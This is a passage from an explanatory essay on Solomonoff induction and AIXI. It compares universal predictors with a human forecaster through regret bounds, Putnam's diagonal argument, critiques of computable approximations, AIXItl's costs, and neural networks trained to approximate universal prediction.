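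The lower figure allows for a guesser who knows more than can be inferred from the counts. For example, the guesser might be certain about 70% of the characters and find three characters equally likely for the other 30%. The first, second and third guesses would still be right 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, but a guesser who stated their actual probabilities for each character would lose only 0.3 × log₂ 3, or 0.48 bits per character.

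Betting can distinguish between these two cases, which counting guesses can't do. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had people divide their money among the 27 possible characters, and paid out 27 times their stake on the right one. If Anna stakes half her money on the right character, she ends the round with 13.5 times as much. After *n* rounds, the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which her money has grown is 4.75*n* minus her total log loss. We can therefore calculate her log loss from her winnings, without inferring her probabilities from her guesses. Teahan and Cleary report that this method gave an upper bound of 1.25 bits per character on the text Shannon had used.

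Shannon also explained why a good guesser can compress text. As *The 75% Ghost* describes it, the sender has an identical twin at the other end of the line who thinks exactly the same way. For each character, the sender transmits only the number of guesses it took to get it right. The twin makes the same guesses in the same order and recovers the text. Most of the numbers are 1, so they take up far less space than the characters.

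The device works only if the guesser always makes the same guesses after the same text, which is premise 1 in another form. If the sender would guess S first and the twin would guess T, the number 1 decodes to the wrong letter, and the twin's later guesses may be wrong too. For a person whose answers vary, we would have to replace both twins with the averaged predictor, which always gives the same probabilities after the same text.

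The twins also give K(H) a concrete meaning. If the receiver has no twin, the sender can first transmit a program for one, which takes K(H) extra bits. This is also the most that M can lose relative to the person.

### When does M draw level?

Suppose Anna loses 1.25 bits per character and M begins by losing 2.25. M's regret then grows by one bit with every character, so M can keep losing at this rate for at most K(H) characters. If it did so for that long, its regret would reach its limit, and its total loss counted from that point could never exceed Anna's. The table shows how long K(H) characters would take if both read 25 characters a second (about 250 words a minute) for eight hours a day.

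| K(H) in bits | Characters before M must draw level | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 1 billion | 3.8 years |
| 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | 36 billion | 137 years |
| 4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 million billion | 15 million years |

These are the latest possible dates if M is always one bit per character worse than Anna. A smaller gap can last longer. A gap of a tenth of a bit, for example, could last for ten times as many characters.

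M would probably improve much sooner, because its regret against every cruder predictor is also bounded. Suppose that 12.5 million bits of linguistic knowledge, plus a short program for using it, were enough to predict English at 1.35 bits per character. If M started at 2.25 bits per character, it could stay 0.9 bits behind this predictor for at most about 14 million characters, or 19 days of reading. M could then still be 0.1 bits per character worse than Anna, who also knows about history and what people tend to say. The limit of K(H) bits on its total regret against her would still apply while it learned the rest.

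The bound is useless when there is too little data, as with Anna's lifetime of rain forecasts. A predictor that gives all 27 characters equal probabilities has a loss of 4.75 bits per character, so M's regret against Anna is at most about 3.5 bits per character, however long her program is. The bound K(H) therefore helps only if it is smaller than 3.5 times the number of characters. Somebody who reads for an hour a day over 60 years reads about 2 billion characters, so K(H) would have to be below 7 billion bits. The genome and Landauer's estimate of memory add up to almost exactly 7 billion bits. So for most people, the bound may not improve on the limit of 3.5 bits per character, even over everything they will ever read.

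We can extend the comparison beyond one person's lifetime. Shannon's subject saw only the preceding 100 characters, so we can define what that person would have guessed at any point in any text. If K(H) is 3.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, the average regret over 10 trillion characters is at most 0.0036 bits per character.

How quickly M has to catch up with Anna also depends on what they are predicting. People forecast things such as words, weather and elections, on which data arrive slowly. They don't state probabilities for everything their eyes are about to see. If Anna could, M might have to catch up with her very quickly, because the senses deliver 3.6 × 10¹⁰ bits in about 36 seconds.

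### When the person keeps learning things AIXI can't see

If Anna has read the novel whose text she is predicting, her memory of it adds perhaps several hundred thousand bits to K(H), and the bound still holds.

Anna's lead can keep growing, however, if she keeps receiving private information. Suppose that rain has a 50% chance each day given AIXI's information, but a friend phones Anna every evening with a forecast that is right nine times out of ten. If she gives the friend's forecast a probability of 0.9, she loses an average of 0.47 bits a day and M loses 1. Her lead grows by an average of 0.53 bits a day for as long as the calls continue.

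Premise 2 fails here, so the dominance proof doesn't apply. A longer program for H doesn't help, because no finite list of past calls includes tomorrow's calls.

Still, 0.53 bits a day is only 194 bits a year. If K(H) is a billion bits, it would take Anna about five million years to get further ahead than the bound would have allowed without the calls. With the tips, the guarantee fails in the long run, but over a human lifetime they could only give her a smaller lead than the size of K(H) already allows. Whether AIXI would keep up with a particular person over a few decades depends on how quickly it learns from the data it has, which we can't work out from the bound.

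### Putnam's diagonal argument

So far we have given M unlimited computing power. A real machine has to use a computable predictor, and Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no such predictor can learn every computable sequence. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define a general method of inductive reasoning. Putnam thought such a method should be computable and should eventually detect any computable pattern, but he proved that no method can meet both requirements.

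Let *p* be any computable predictor. We build a sequence one bit at a time:

1. Run *p* on the bits so far to find the probability it gives to a 1.
2. If this is above 1/2, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
3. Go back to the first step.

The bit we write never had a probability above 1/2, so *p* loses at least one bit at every step and never learns the pattern. Yet the sequence is computable, because we generated it by running *p*. A program that follows the same recipe predicts every bit with certainty and loses nothing. So *p*'s regret against this program grows without limit. (If *p*'s probabilities are real numbers that we can compute only approximately, we may be unable to tell whether one is exactly 1/2. It is enough to estimate each probability to within 0.01 and write the bit that looks less likely. The actual bit then never has a probability above 0.51.)

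The theorem also applies to Anna. If she is computable, there is a computable sequence that she would never learn, however long she looked at it.

But the rival that defeats *p* has to contain *p*, so the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from keeping up with Anna on every sequence. A machine that contained a program for H could use it. Given programs for all 8 billion people alive, a machine could mix them with equal weights, and its regret against the best forecaster among them would be at most log₂ of 8 billion, or about 33 bits. That machine would be computable, but its program would be enormous, because it would already contain the information that M has to acquire by making mistakes.

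### Why approximating M doesn't escape the problem

Sterkenburg argues that Levin's class of predictors does not avoid Putnam's argument. M belongs to the class it dominates, and a program can approach M(*x*) from below. But a forecast is the ratio M(*x*1)/M(*x*), and Sterkenburg gave a short proof in 2019 that no program can approach these ratios from below.

Suppose a program could estimate M's probabilities from below. We write a row of 1s and, for each length of the row, let the program improve its estimate of the probability that another 1 comes next. If the row never ended, the sequence would be computable and M would learn it, so for some length the estimate must pass 1/2. We write a 0 at that point, then start a new row of 1s and repeat. An estimate from below never exceeds the true value, so M's probability for a 1 was above 1/2 wherever we wrote a 0. The resulting sequence is computable,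 so M should learn it, but M gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 infinitely often, which is a contradiction.

M's forecasts are still limit computable, but a forecaster can't wait forever for the estimates to settle, so it must decide when to stop and use the current one. If it decides by a computable rule, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, the forecaster is relying on something uncomputable. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction *method*. The regret bound still holds for M, but nobody can get the same guarantee by building something close to M.

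Defenders of M often describe it as a gold standard that real systems should approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M, because we can choose a universal machine and a time limit under which that predictor is the only program considered. Insisting on an ordinary programming language would rule out such tricks, but we would then need a reason to prefer that language, and he thinks such reasons are really arguments for particular assumptions about the data.

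Neth makes a related argument that two defences of M can't be used together. Defenders respond to the complaint that M depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine by saying that different versions of M almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. They also say that we can use computable approximations, since nobody can compute M itself. Neth argues that these approximations need not come to agree, so the first defence doesn't carry over to them.

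For example, suppose one approximation has time to run only very simple programs, while the other includes a program for the binary digits of π. The first may give each of those digits a probability of 1/2 forever, while the second eventually predicts each one with near certainty. Putnam's argument implies that every approximation must fail on some computable sequence, and different approximations can fail on different sequences. We could require all acceptable approximations to leave out the same sequences, but that would mean assuming in advance that those patterns never occur, which M was supposed to avoid.

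The dominance proof therefore applies to an approximation, just as it does to M, if the approximation includes Anna or something that predicts about as well as she does. If it includes neither, the theory of M doesn't guarantee that it will catch up with her.

### AIXItl

AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, considers only programs of at most *l* bits and runs each one for at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program is a complete agent that outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will go on to collect. AIXI*tl* takes the action from the program with the highest estimate, rather than averaging over possible worlds as AIXI does.

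A program could win this selection by overestimating the reward its actions will bring. To prevent this, AIXI*tl* first searches all formal proofs up to some length and admits only programs proved never to overestimate their expected reward, as AIXI defines it. A program that always estimates zero passes easily but is never chosen. Hutter proved that, by AIXI's standard, AIXI*tl* is at least as good as any agent within the limits whose estimates have such a proof.

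Anna would have difficulty qualifying, because she would need to attach a value to each of her decisions, never overestimate it in any situation, and have a reasonably short proof that she never does. People are often overconfident, and even if someone never is, a proof of that may not exist. So an excellent decision-maker can fit within the limits on length and time and still have no influence on what AIXI*tl* does.

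Computing time is the greater obstacle. In each cycle AIXI*tl* may have to run nearly 2^(*l*+1) programs for *t* steps each, and the time needed for the initial search grows exponentially with the permitted length of proofs. With *l* = 100, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need 80,000 years to run each of them for a single step. With *l* equal to a billion, the low estimate of what a person remembers, the number of programs has 300 million digits.

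We could drop the proofs and build only a forecaster, by mixing the predictions of all programs that stay within the limits. Its regret against Anna would be bounded if her program were among them, but running it would take just as much computation. If a person's program is a billion bits long, M's total log loss exceeds theirs by at most a billion bits, which is large but still a practical quantity. Finding that program by trying them all is impossible in practice, because it takes on the order of 2 to the power of a billion runs.

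### Neural networks trained to predict like M

Training a neural network means adjusting it gradually to reduce its errors, which avoids having to try every program. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), by Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, investigates whether networks can learn to approximate M by being trained to predict data generated by universal Turing machines. This is a form of *meta-learning*, where a network is trained on so many different tasks that it can learn a new one from a short history.

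A small example shows why this might work. Suppose that three quarters of the training sequences are fair coin tosses, one quarter consist entirely of 1s, and the network is given 1, 1, 1. Coin tosses begin this way one time in eight, so among training sequences with this beginning, 3 in 11 are coin tosses and 8 in 11 are all 1s. The next bit is a 1 with probability 8/11 + 3/22, or 86%, and a network can minimise its average log loss only by giving that probability, even if nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it. If the training data instead come from random programs on a universal machine, the forecasts that minimise the average loss are those of M, apart from the effects of limits on time and length.

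*Learning Universal Predictors* concludes that such data can help networks learn universal prediction strategies. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports that Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, did better on this data than the other types. They did worse on sequences whose lengths weren't in the training data, which later work attributes to how they encode positions. This is a serious flaw in a network meant to approximate M, because M's guarantee covers sequences of every length, but a better position encoding may fix it.

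*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* also describes a 2025 study by Wan and Mei that treats language models as approximations of Solomonoff induction. Additional training helped Transformers more on examples they had predicted badly than on ones they had predicted well. A Bayesian mixture would behave the same way, because surprising data shift its weights the most. But training by small adjustments generally changes any network more where its errors are larger, so the result is only weak evidence that the network contains anything like M.

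*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) is about how robust these learned predictors are. They may not be robust, because training only reduces the average loss over the sequences the network is likely to be given, whereas dominance holds on every sequence. A particular 100-bit program turns up about once in 10³⁰ random programs, and one as long as Anna's would never turn up, so a network could handle either very badly without any noticeable effect on its average loss.

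Language models learn from human writing rather than from random programs, so they have much better material for imitating people. They are also very good at compressing text, which some researchers take as a sign that they approximate M. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that compression is too weak a test. An ordinary file compressor can shrink a text by exploiting repeated phrases and uneven frequencies, but it can't shrink the digits of π this way, even though a short program generates them. The paper's preferred method is to run large numbers of small machines and count how often each output appears, which estimates M's probabilities directly. This works only for outputs short enough for small machines to produce, which rules out a person's forecasts.

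Sterkenburg is sceptical for a different reason. He discusses a 2025 experiment in which Mingard and colleagues gave networks random settings and recorded which true-or-false functions they computed. Simple functions, as measured by a standard compression algorithm, came up far more often than complicated ones. Mingard and colleagues saw a resemblance to the greater weight M gives to short programs. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may help to explain why networks learn well, but he sees no use in treating one compression algorithm's measure of simplicity as a stand-in for M's. Every real learner favours some patterns over others, and one has to find out which data it suits.

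The same applies to any contest between a network and Anna. A network can predict English text better than she does without being universal in any sense, and that success would not guarantee that it forecasts rain better than she does. To test that, one would have to let both bet on the weather, as Cover and King's subjects bet on letters, and compare their winnings.
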